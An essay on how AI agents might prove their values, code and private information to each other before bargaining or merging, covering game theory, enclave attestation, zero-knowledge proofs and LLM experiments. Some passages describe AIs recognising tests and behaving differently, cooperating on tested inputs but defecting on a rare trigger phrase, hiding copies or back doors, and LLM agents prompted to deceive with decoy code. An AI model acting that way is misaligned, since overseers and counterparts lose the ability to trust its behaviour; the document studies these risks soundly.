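Evidence can also help an opponent attack. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) adapted an example from a model of war by political scientists Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. The example uses the earlier contest over 100 units, in which A's chance of winning a fight is equally likely to be 80 or 20 per cent, and only A knows which. Each side loses 10 units by fighting. This time B makes one offer, and they fight if A rejects it.

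A strong A expects 70 units from a fight and a weak A expects 10. If B offers 70, A always accepts and B keeps 30. If B offers 10, a weak A accepts and B keeps 90, while a strong A fights and B expects 10. That averages 50, so B offers 10 and a strong A goes to war. In general, B makes the low offer whenever the probability that A is strong is below

(p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c_A + c_B),

where p_S and p_W are a strong and a weak A's chances of winning, and c_A and c_B are the costs of fighting as shares of the prize. Here the threshold is 0.6/0.8, or three quarters.

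If A could prove its strength and reveal nothing else, B would offer a strong A 70 units and they would avoid the war. But A has a weak point in one of two places, which B considers equally likely. B can launch a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war. Suppose hitting the weak point gains B 5 units and costs A 15, while attacking the wrong place costs B 8. B would lose 1.5 units on average by guessing, so it doesn't attack. However, any inspectors who assess A's strength will also see where the weak point is.

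A strong A that admitted them would get an offer of 70 and then lose 15 to the attack, so it does better to keep them out and fight. A weak A has no reason to admit them either, so B learns nothing about A's strength when A keeps them out. B still offers 10, and a strong A still goes to war.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, A admits the inspectors only if B has committed to offering A a share equal to A's chance of winning and to leaving the weak point alone.

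| Arrangement | Strong A gets | Weak A gets | B gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stays silent and B offers 10 | 70, by fighting | 10 | 50 |
| A admits inspectors without conditions | 55 | −5 | 65 |
| A admits them if B will offer 80 or 20 and not attack | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| A admits them if B will offer 75 or 15 and not attack | 75 | 15 | 55 |

With these numbers, the terms DiGiovanni and Clifton chose give A everything peace saves, but slightly lower offers would make both sides better off. Commitments alone would not be enough, because a weak A would claim to be strong to get 75 units instead of 15.

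A 2014 result by Jeanne Hagenbach and two co-authors helps explain why the weak point matters. Full unraveling is guaranteed if no chain of types, each wanting to pass for the next, leads back to where it started. When A has only its outside option to prove, every type wants to pass for a higher one, so the chain ends at the top. But if A's weak point could be in either of two places, the chain forms a loop, because A always wants B to think the weak point is in the other place.

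### Proving one thing and hiding another

A would not need to set conditions if it could prove its strength without revealing its weak point. In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) analyse a sender with two hidden traits. The sender gains if the receiver learns that its quality is high and loses if the receiver learns anything about the other trait. In their numerical example, senders get a payoff of about 0.71 if nobody reveals anything. A high-quality sender gets 1 by proving only its quality and −1 by revealing everything.

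Silence by everyone can still be an equilibrium, because a high-quality sender may fear that the receiver will treat proof of quality as a sign of one version of the other trait. Gieczewski and Titova reject equilibria that depend on such suspicion. They rule out an equilibrium if some group of types could announce a joint deviation that only they are able and willing to join, and all of them would gain if the receiver understood who was joining. High-quality senders could do that here, so the only remaining prediction is that they prove their quality and hide the rest.

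To prove one private trait without revealing another, an agent needs evidence that separates the two. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that an AI may have to share its source code or all the parameters of its neural network. If the network has no cleanly separated modules, revealing one trait may expose others that an opponent can exploit.

Even an agent that can prove any part of its information may choose not to. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village lies at the foot of a mountain and its warriors camp somewhere above. Warriors at higher altitudes are tougher. An invader wants to land its paratroopers close to the camp, and the village wants them to land far up the mountain. With the camp's height measured on a scale from 0 to 1, villages reveal camps above about 0.38. Villages hide lower camps, which make up about 62 per cent of the possible locations, because the invader's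 best guess is higher than the real camp. The villages that hide their camps fight, although in some cases both sides would have preferred a settlement.

### Disclosure on conditions

Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, showed that agents with private information who can make conditional commitments but cannot prove anything can reach exactly the payoffs that are *feasible* (some joint plan delivers them), incentive compatible, and *interim individually rational*. The last requirement is a version of the participation constraint. Each agent, knowing its own type, must expect at least what it would get if the others punished it as harshly as they could without knowing its type.

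In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, the 2023 version of their paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem that does not require incentive compatibility. Every feasible payoff that meets the participation constraint, including every ex post efficient one, can be achieved in equilibrium.

In this construction, each agent submits a device that reads the others' devices. If all the devices match, each discloses its owner's type and plays its part in a plan that depends on everyone's true type. If one agent submits something else, the other devices disclose nothing to it and punish it. The participation constraint ensures that the punished agent does no better than it would by following the plan. An agent also cannot follow the plan while lying about its type, because the plan uses the type its device discloses.

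The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that a trader can always report a false value, which is why it requires incentive compatibility. Requiring proof removes that assumption. If B has to prove its value, it cannot pretend to have a lower one, so the traders can trade efficiently, balance the budget and take part willingly without needing an extra 1/6 from outside.

Suppose A values the plot at 0.3 and B values it at 0.5. In the sealed-offer auction, these two failed to trade. With conditional disclosure, each can submit a device that proves its value only if the other's device will do the same and accept a price halfway between the two values. They then trade at 0.4. The condition protects B, because if A learned B's value first, it could hold out for 0.5.

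The participation constraint here is weak. It only requires each agent to do at least as well under the plan as under the worst punishment the others can impose, which may be far worse than being left alone. Some of the efficient outcomes the theorem allows are therefore deals made under threat. The agents also need to choose the same plan, because mismatched devices trigger punishment.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that schemes like this one require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

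### A program that checks before it discloses

The devices in the folk theorem cooperate only with exact matches, so they are as fragile as Tennenholtz's program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore wrote a more flexible one, which extends Oesterheld's method of simulating the opponent. It makes two decisions, and when two agents use it they work roughly like this:

1. To choose an action, A's program simulates B's to see whether it will disclose B's type. If it won't, A's program punishes B. If it will, A's program simulates B's action and plays its own part in the plan only if B would do so too.
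2. To decide whether to disclose A's type, the program simulates both of B's decisions. It discloses only if B would disclose in return and would also act as the equilibrium requires.

Each program has to simulate the other, and the simulations would never end if the programs always checked what the other will do. So at every level of simulation, a program has a small chance ε of disclosing without checking. It has a similar chance of playing its part in the plan as soon as it sees that the other has disclosed. The programs at each level share the same random draws, so they stop checking together. Separate draws would not work, because the number of simulations grows with each level and they would all have to stop at once. The programs also cannot see which level they are on, so they cannot tell a simulation from the real decision.

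Two copies of the program always carry out the plan. The simulations stop once the draws at two successive levels are both below ε. If ε is 1 per cent, this takes about 10,000 levels on average, compared with 100 for Oesterheld's simpler program. Running 10,000 levels would take a lot of computing if each simulation ran an entire AI.

An agent that submits a different program can exploit the moments when its partner doesn't check. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that the most it can gain on average is

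δ = ū × [(1 − ε)⁻² − 1],

where ū is the largest payoff that any player can get in the game. With ε at 1 per cent, the part in brackets is 1/0.9801 − 1, or about 0.0203. If the largest payoff is 100 units, deviating gains an agent at most about 2 units. The proof in fact supports a slightly tighter limit of 1.99 units, as long as no payoff is negative.

This margin also covers cases where A's program happens to disclose A's type to a B that it then punishes. The bound accounts for any harm this does within the game, but B will still know A's weak point when they next meet.

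### Copies in a sealed box

If A shares its source code, B may be able to read A's private information from the code before A's program has decided whether to disclose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that agents might keep their strategy and their private information in separate modules and show only the strategy.

They also suggest that each agent place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies can inspect each other's full code but cannot act outside the box. They work out what the agents' commitment devices will do and report the resulting actions and disclosures to the originals. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device has withheld, the box deletes its contents. The agents need no mediator, because the copies make all the strategic decisions and the box only provides security.

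Enforcing that rule would be difficult even if the hardware were perfect. A's weak point is in one of two places, so B needs only a single yes-or-no answer to learn which. B's copy could accept the deal to signal one location and refuse it to signal the other. It could also trigger the deletion on purpose as a signal. A would have to check B's copy for such tricks before putting its secrets in the box.

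### Hiding a report does not make it true

DiGiovanni and Clifton mention *secure multi-party computation* as one technology that might help build their devices. It lets several parties calculate a result from their private inputs while revealing only the result, but it does not check that the inputs are true. In the merger example, a 20-type could enter 60 as easily as it could say 60, and nobody else would see the false figure. The technology also does not get around the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which holds even if the traders have a mediator that keeps every secret and follows every instruction.

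The parties may also have goals that the cryptography doesn't cover. *Data Curation from Privacy-Aware Agents* (2022) describes research on participants who want to free-ride on others' contributions or be the only one who learns the result.

Other cryptographic tools also can't guarantee that what an agent reports is true. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes a commitment scheme in which a sender locks in a bit that the receiver cannot read until the sender reveals it, and that the sender cannot change. This would help with the 35–65 split, which fails if one agent hears the other's report before making its own. Both agents could lock in their reports before revealing them, but either could still lock in a lie. *Graph-Theoretic Characterization of Noise Capacity of Conditional Disclosure of Secrets* (2025) studies a method that leaks nothing about a secret unless a stated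 condition holds. The method enforces only that condition, whereas DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem also needs the secret to be true.

In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. With these proofs, someone can run a mechanism without publishing its rules, and participants can still verify that the rules give them a reason to be honest and that the outcome follows from the rules. The proofs don't show that the participants' reports are true. Honest reporting still depends on the incentives the rules create, so the limits on incentive-compatible mechanisms still apply.

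Someone who knows the truth has to vouch for it. In the example of the two plots, A claimed that an outsider had offered it something worth 7. If the outsider had signed the offer digitally, A could prove that the offer existed. *COD-ssi* (2026) describes a scheme for disclosing selected parts of a signed credential. A similar scheme could let A show B the value of the offer while hiding the bidder's name, but B would still have to trust the signature of a bidder that might be A's ally.

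### Can an agent prove its values?

Outsiders can confirm an offer or count an army, but they have no direct knowledge of an AI's values and must infer them from its code or behaviour.

Code is hard to interpret. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, and that separately trained agents may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers deliberately coordinate. Values are probably at least as hard to interpret. The folk theorem also assumes that each agent knows its own type, and an AI unsure of its own values could not prove them to anyone.

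Behaviour is easier to show, but A may choose what B sees. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, by the economists Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), models a sender that publicly commits to one experiment and may then privately run more and show only some of the results. If the receiver is unsure enough about how many more the sender can run, and the sender could gain by picking results, the sender does worse in every equilibrium than if it could commit to showing everything. Suppose an AI with the wrong values has a 10 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. A pass is good evidence of the right values if the test was run only once, but an AI with the wrong values that can run it 20 times in private has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one pass to show. This also hurts an AI with the right values, because B will discount its honest result. B could run the tests itself,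 but A might recognise them and behave differently.

Intentions are less of a problem, because a commitment can take the place of proof. If A's program prevents it from attacking, B doesn't need to know whether A would like to. But the agents still need to prove their values, because the successor acts on whatever values they report. In the earlier example, A could misreport how much it values each of the two plots without breaking any commitment.

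Two AIs might be able to prove only some of their private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton extended Forges's theorem to agents that can make conditional commitments and unconditionally disclose any part of their type. Such agents can reach the feasible payoffs that meet the participation constraint and are incentive compatible with respect to whatever they have not disclosed. If A and B proved their outside options, they could therefore avoid the shortfall of 6.4 units, but they would still need a rule that gave them reason to report their values honestly.

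## How can an agent check that the code it is shown is the code that runs?

Program equilibrium works only if each agent reads the program that will control the other. A could cheat by showing B a cooperative program while a different one decides what happens to the land. Most papers on program equilibrium assume that B has the real program. Researchers who hope that advanced AIs will avoid conflict by inspecting copies of each other concede that the literature barely discusses how B could tell a true copy from a fake.

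A could let B read its code directly on the machine that sends A's messages. But that machine might hold a modified copy while the original runs elsewhere, and other copies might be offline, waiting for a signal. B would have to show that none of these exist. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists the burden of proving negative claims among the main challenges in checking agreements about AI. Open access would also let B take a working copy of A.

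A digital signature shows only that whoever holds a secret key approved a file. If A holds the key, A can sign the fake, so the signature has to come from someone or something A does not control, such as the owner of its server or a chip inside the server.

Even if B confirms that A is running the program B was shown, B can still be misled. Suppose the program will hand over the southern plot as soon as B hands over the northern one. A may already have leased the southern plot to a third AI, or started a separate process that will flood it next week. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, points out that even if an AI rebuilt itself to be easy to read, others would need substantial resources to make sure it had not secretly changed something in its environment first.

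B therefore has to trust both the device it checks and the circumstances that connect the device to the outcome B cares about. In 2016, attackers exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund on a blockchain, and drained about $50 million. Checking the code more carefully might have prevented the loss. In 2022, the blockchain currency system Terra lost about $45 billion in market value within a week. More careful checking would not have prevented this, because Terra's programs had no bug. Its currency held its value only while people trusted the trading scheme behind it.

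### Building the successor together

Dai claims that a jointly built successor is easier to check than an existing AI. One reason to accept this is that A and B can start with an empty machine and both watch every part go in. They can also choose a design that both find easy to read. Leskelä argues that when agents of similar ability build a system together, each can be fairly confident that no other has secretly biased it. But a much more capable agent might propose a part with a flaw that its partner cannot find.

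The agents don't have to trust each other's tools either. Each can follow the agreed instructions on its own machines and then compare *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes. If the hashes match, neither agent added extra code, although both copies will contain any flaw in the instructions. If the successor is a neural network, both machines must also do the arithmetic exactly the same way. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes research that removes differences between machines so that several parties can repeat a computation and settle disputes through a referee, provided at least one party is honest.

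The successor then has to run somewhere that neither agent can tamper with. Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states could set up a data centre that all of them have verified, and run sensitive computations there without revealing the contents. They think states cannot yet reliably check compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their plan also requires new verification hardware in other data centres, because they assume developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, so inspecting only the largest ones would not be enough. Two merging AIs would also have to check more than the successor's data centre, since a hidden copy of A elsewhere could hold back resources and compete with the successor.

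### Asking someone else to check

A third party that both agents trust could inspect their code and report what it finds. But, as Dai noted, once only two groups remained, there would be no third party.

Leskelä considers an *arbitrator*, a system with far more computing power than the agents it serves. It would check whether agents intend to keep their promises, and others would handle any punishment. The last two groups could build one together. Building an arbitrator would be easier than building a successor in that they wouldn't have to agree on how to weigh their goals. But the arbitrator would have to understand both agents well enough to catch either one lying, which a successor doesn't need to do.

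It is unclear how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be. Leskelä notes that no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. Researchers have spent years trying to reproduce the behaviour of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, and still cannot reproduce much of it. An arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on indirect evidence, such as an agent's history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. It would also have to grow as the agents grew, and its running costs might exceed the gains from the deals it made possible.

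With more agents, a chain of trust might require fewer resources. A and B may not understand each other, but A may share many components with C, and C may have a long history with B. C can then vouch for each to the other. Leskelä calls the link between this idea and plausible practical cases shaky, and a chain of trust cannot help the last two groups.

When a check needs both sides to take part, Leskelä expects it to support cooperation better than extortion. An agent has a reason to inspect a promise that would benefit it, but it can refuse to inspect evidence that a threat is real. Simple automatic devices are an exception because they can make a destructive threat credible without the target's help.

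### How attestation works

A chip might be able to replace the third party. Many server processors can create an *enclave*, or *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or secretly change. The processor can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement identifying the program running there.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how this works on chips made by AMD. If A used such a chip to identify itself to B, the steps would be roughly these:

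1. During manufacture, AMD puts a unique secret into the chip. A small security processor derives a signing key from this secret and the version of its internal software, and AMD issues a certificate for the key.
2. When A's program starts, the security processor hashes each page of its initial memory together with the result so far. Changing one byte, or loading the pages in a different order, changes the final fingerprint.
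3. B sends a random number, and A's program asks for a report that includes it. The security processor signs a report containing the number, the fingerprint and details of the chip's security settings.
4. B checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of the code A showed it. The random number proves that A has not reused an old report.

A's program can add the hash of an encryption key to the report, so B knows its messages reach the program inside the enclave. As long as the hardware is secure, A cannot forge a report, because it never holds the chip's signing key.

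However, the fingerprint covers only what the machine loads at launch. The machine may load an AI's weights, the numbers that determine how its neural network behaves, from a disk afterwards. The launch program could hash the weights and include the result in the report, but B would have to read that program to check that it does this correctly.

Large AI models also need graphics processors (GPUs). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends the protected area to them. The main processor and the GPU each supply a report, and encryption protects the data that passes between them.

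Even a perfect attestation doesn't rule out a hidden back door in A's program, because a program with one gets a valid report too. Asad and colleagues therefore describe the fingerprint as "identity, not behavior". The report also doesn't show B whether A has copies on other machines.

The operator can also shut the enclave down at any time. If A runs the machine and loses the coin toss over the successor's weights, it can cut the power. If the agents gave the enclave the only keys to their assets before the toss, A could not recover its assets by switching off the machine, but it might still be able to destroy both agents' access to their assets.

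### When the suspect owns the machine

Enclaves only partly protect against a dishonest operator, because users still have to trust the chipmaker and whoever physically holds the hardware.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, showed that attestation depends heavily on who physically holds the machine. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report about any program. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU workloads without protection. Earlier research had estimated that a similar setup would cost about $170,000. Besides having physical access, the attacker must compromise the core of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

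Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope because they expect a trustworthy data-centre operator to guard the machines. When an AI tries to prove to a rival what code it is running, the operator may be the AI itself or its owner, and either would have access to the machine and a reason to cheat.

Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation from an earlier generation of AMD chips. B can reject reports from chips with known weaknesses, but it cannot know about weaknesses that only A has discovered. Updates may not help either. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot update the memory encryption in its current processors.

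They report that some services have begun checking where a machine is, or accepting only listed processors in secure buildings. This stops A from using a machine under its own control, but B now has to trust the owner of the building. If A and B have no neutral party they both trust, they could guard a machine together, much as Harack and colleagues propose for states.

### Bargaining inside an enclave

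An enclave that did work could let agents show each other secrets they would otherwise keep. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies an inventor who needs money from an investor.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 units with investment but only 40 if the inventor develops it alone. An investor who sees the idea can use it without paying, so the inventor keeps it secret and gets 40. In the proposed arrangement, each side sends an AI into an enclave, like the sealed box for copies. The inventor's AI reveals the idea, and the two AIs bargain over a price. If they agree, the enclave releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything. If the AIs split the gain of 60 equally, the investor pays 70 and keeps 30.

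Because real enclaves can fail, Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that nobody can reconstruct it unless k of them collude. Let p be the chance of detecting any one provider's breach, and C the penalty each provider pays if the group is caught. Colluding does not pay as long as the secret is worth at most

k × C × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of 10 units, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to 10 units, while a scheme that only fails if three providers collude can protect a secret worth up to 210 units. If an invention is worth more than the scheme can protect, the inventor reveals only part of it. Merging AIs may have secrets worth far more than any such limit, because learning of a weakness in A might let B take everything A owns. Someone would also have to be strong enough to collect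 the penalty.

The arrangement prevents theft and also stops the inventor from exaggerating the idea's value, because the investor's AI can inspect the idea. But in the model, both sides know what share of the value the inventor could get alone, so it does not cover false claims about private outside options.

The AIs inside an enclave also have to recognise that they are safe. A language model performs the same calculations there as on an ordinary server, so it can learn where it is only from what people or other programs tell it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play the inventor's agent in 2,000 runs and used another model to score how much each revealed, from 0 to 1.

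| What the model learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It is in an enclave, with no evidence | 0.445 |
| It is in an enclave, and attestation succeeded | 0.468 |
| It is in an enclave, but attestation failed | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim thus had a larger effect on average than adding a successful attestation. The average effect of attestation was small, but it varied greatly between models. Seven revealed more after a successful check and three revealed less, while all ten revealed less after a failed one. None of the runs took place in a real enclave, and a model might withhold information for reasons other than doubts about security.

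### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A could avoid trusting a chipmaker by using zero-knowledge proofs. It would first use a commitment scheme to fix its weights without revealing them. With each output, it would then supply a proof that the committed network produces that output from the given input.

To make such a proof, A rewrites the network's calculations as equations. Many of these are very large sums, which A can prove with a method called *sumcheck*. In each round, B sends a random challenge and A's answer halves the problem, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. If A starts with a false total, it will almost certainly give an answer that B can recognise as wrong. For steps that are hard to write as sums, A proves that each pair of input and output values appears in a table fixed in advance. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the network separately, and the verifier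 also checks that the committed weights belong to the model the prover announced.

B can check a proof quickly, but A may need a long time to make one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a proving time of 388 seconds and a verification time of about 2.4 seconds for one run of a model with 7 billion weights. The paper's own lighter method takes milliseconds for each step, but its proofs are nearly 20 times larger. Xia and colleagues report that proving one pass through a model with 13 billion weights takes close to 15 minutes.

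*DiFR* (2025) says such proofs take too much computation to be practical for language models, citing an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from the 13-billion-weight model (a token is a word or part of a word). The estimate assumes that every token needs a separate proof of a full pass through the model. Xia and colleagues describe newer systems that prove a whole answer at once, one of which manages 86 to 174 tokens a minute. At that speed, 2,000 tokens would take 11 to 24 minutes, but the models used were about a fiftieth to a hundredth as large. They also list one company's claim, not peer-reviewed, of 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights.

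Proving time may grow more slowly than model size. Xia and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system that proves how well a committed model performs on inputs an auditor picks. Making the model 104 times larger increased the proving time for a 512-token check only 8.3 times, from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, though these times cover only some of the operations. B could use a similar system to test a successor on questions B chooses.

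Even a proof that takes little compute establishes only what B asked about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who learns that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, expects a forklift, and receives an elephant. A could also prove that the network it committed to output a decision to hand over the southern plot, and then let a different program act and keep the plot.

### From one answer to every answer

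Ideally, B would have a proof covering everything A might do. *Formal verification* offers this for some software by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification in every case. Engineers have verified seL4 this way, the core of an operating system that has run on uncrewed military helicopters.

The software that checks such proofs can also have bugs. Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for them and found seven ways to make the proof checker Rocq accept a false theorem. The developers fixed the bugs, and users can reduce the risk by running a proof through several independently written checkers. Writing the specification is harder. An engineer can state exactly which files a program may open, but nobody knows how to state with the same precision that a neural network will pursue a fair compromise between A's and B's goals.

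B cannot read A's goals directly from its weights either, because training sets billions of numbers and none of them is labelled with a plan or a preference. B can use the weights to calculate A's response to any particular input, but it cannot test every input. If A recognises 50,000 different tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens. So A could cooperate on every message B tests and defect when it reads one rare phrase or sees evidence that B has already handed over its plot.

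Leskelä thinks AIs built with current methods may be as messy and opaque as human brains, whereas early writers on AI safety often assumed that advanced AIs would have elegant designs that similar agents could read. Humans might even be better than AIs at showing that they are honest, because humans share an evolutionary history and are adapted to cooperate, while AIs from different developers may have little in common. Dividing an AI into modules would make each part easier to study, but Leskelä doubts that this would be enough, since an agent could use trustworthy-looking modules for dishonest ends.

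This weakens Dai's case for building a successor together. A and B could agree on every step of its training and still not know what goals it had learned. Cryptographic proofs can show that they followed the steps, but not that the network learned the agreed compromise. The proofs are also slow to produce. For a common method of adjusting an existing model, Xia and colleagues report that proving each training step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times longer than the step itself.

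### The developer can change the code

An AI cannot bind itself to a promise on its own if its developer can retrain it. Suppose A sincerely agrees to exchange plots of land with B, and B can read A's code perfectly. If A's developer retrains it the next day, the new version may keep both plots. A fresh attestation that covered the weights would reveal the change, but B might already have handed over its land by then.

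The developer would have to join the commitment, for example by running A on hardware that rejects new weights unless B consents. Developers have good reason to refuse, since retraining and shutdown let them correct an AI that turns out to have the wrong goals. They might accept a narrower promise, under which they could still change A but the southern plot would change hands whatever A later wanted. That would secure the exchange of plots, but not a merger in which A hands over everything it controls.

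B would also need evidence that the developer will keep its word. A company can sign a contract that a court will enforce, which an AI may be unable to do. A developer that runs both A and B is better able to vouch for one to the other, because it knows which code it has given each of them, provided that neither has a copy the developer doesn't know about.

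## What have experiments with current AI systems found?

No experiment appears to have tested a merger between AIs. Researchers have tested some of the abilities a merger would need by having language models write programs that other models can read and bargain while each keeps its limit secret. A security incident in July 2026 showed how a large group of AI agents behaved when they could message each other.

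### Can a model understand another program?

An AI agent can rely on another agent's program only if it understands that program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models understand 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model read a program and predicted whether it would cooperate ten times in a row with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. It was still right 84 per cent of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was mostly following the code's logic.

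These programs averaged only 76 lines, and the question was narrow. An error rate of one in eight would be alarming for an AI about to hand over everything it owns. The models also did worse on programs that make random choices, and Oesterheld's method of cooperating by simulation relies on such programs.

### Models that write programs for each other to read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play two games, a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players, one red and one blue, move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

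Each pair played ten matches, and the researchers ran every pairing ten times. Before each new match, both sides could read the code the other had just used and write a new program. While running, that program could also read its opponent's current code. The prompt told Kimi-K2 to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so using deception where that would help.

Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. Those written with the deceptive prompt made the most attempts to exploit an opponent and were the only ones that often tried to mislead it. But deceptive agents did not score much more than their opponents. Cooperative agents lost a moderate number of points to the other two types.

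In one Coin Game match, a deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and to hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simpler strategy. The opponent could read the agent's code but not its plan. But the finished program left out the decoy, and its main loop openly predicted the opponent's move.

The researchers also used the average scores to model a population in which higher-scoring types spread. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score displaced both other types. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either a population of cooperative agents or a population of deceptive ones could last. Since a few sentences in the prompt determined which type Kimi-K2 would be, these results are weak evidence of how an AI with lasting goals of its own would behave.

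### Did seeing the code make a difference?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not report a version of the games with the code hidden, so their results do not show how much cooperation came from reading it. Two findings suggest that reading code while playing was not essential. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which needs only a record of the opponent's moves. A single-round game would be a better test, because a program that cannot see its opponent's code would have nothing to respond to.

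Other evidence on transparency is mixed. Duclaux and colleagues found that transparency increased cooperation, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study in which agents that learned by trial and error did not settle on cooperation even though they were transparent to each other.

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies are fragile, so in a smaller experiment Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked two instances of DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that would cooperate with similar code, without letting them agree on the text. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. Once both had cooperated in a round, they almost always did so again. But the prompt also suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat when the code was hard to judge, so some of this cooperation may not have depended on similarity.

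In all these games, the researchers' software guaranteed that the program each side read was the one that ran. Two AIs planning a merger would have to establish this themselves.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, studied three small games in which both players always received the same payoff, so they had no conflict of interest. The two sides took turns, with o4-mini reading the code of the partner's program and then writing, testing and revising a program in response. The programs reached the best outcome almost immediately. In one of the games, both players get 11 if they both choose the first option, but both lose 30 if one of them chooses the second instead.

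The method worked less well in a grid world where two agents had to collect food together. Average scores rose and fell from one revision to the next, and got worse towards the end. The finished programs also did not read each other's code while running, so neither could make its cooperation depend on what the other would do. Lin and colleagues therefore tested something closer to the work that remains after A and B have agreed on a goal, and this was difficult even in a fairly simple world.

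### Bargaining when both sides have a secret

Researchers have trained models to negotiate in ordinary language since at least 2017, when Lewis and colleagues taught them to divide bundles of items. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment much closer to the sale in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Each seller had a secret minimum price, and each buyer had a secret maximum. The seller posted a price, and the two then exchanged offers and messages for up to ten rounds.

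Five models each negotiated as both buyer and seller with every model, including themselves, over the same 600 items. A sale could benefit both sides in two thirds of these 15,000 negotiations, and the models completed about 94 per cent of those sales.

| Model | Worthwhile sales completed as buyer | As seller | Share of the gains as buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 96% | 47% | 77% |
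| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 92% | 45% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 95% | 34% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 92% | 35% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 95% | 24% | 58% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price quickly enough to close most deals. The high opening price has the same purpose as claiming an outside option of 60 when the real one is 20, although the prompt had advised the models to open aggressively. Bergemann and colleagues measured offers, deals and gains, so their results don't show how often a model lied about its limit in its messages.

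When no worthwhile sale was possible, the models nearly always walked away. The main exceptions occurred when o3 was the buyer. GPT-4.1 accepted a price below its minimum in 11.5 per cent of these negotiations with o3, though its instructions prohibited this. An AI that made the same mistake in merger talks would accept less than it could get without merging.

### How close did they come to the theoretical limit?

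Bergemann and colleagues cite the theorem as background but do not calculate its limit for their traders. That limit can be roughly estimated from how they chose the secret prices. For an item listed on Craigslist at $100, the seller's minimum was equally likely to be anything from $30 to $45, and the buyer's maximum anything from $20 to $105. The earlier limit of 84 per cent does not apply, because it depends on both values coming from the same range.

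For these ranges, the best procedure without a subsidy completes a sale only if the buyer's maximum is at least about $7.20 above the seller's minimum. It misses 11 per cent of the worthwhile sales but only about 1 per cent of the gains, because the missed sales are the least valuable. A fixed price of $45 does almost as well. No procedure that strategic traders would willingly join can complete more than about 89 per cent of the worthwhile sales.

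The models' 94 per cent also includes items from Amazon with different price ranges. The theorem assumes that traders know how likely each secret price is, whereas the models saw only the item's past prices. The comparison is therefore loose, but it suggests that the models completed more sales than perfectly strategic traders could have.

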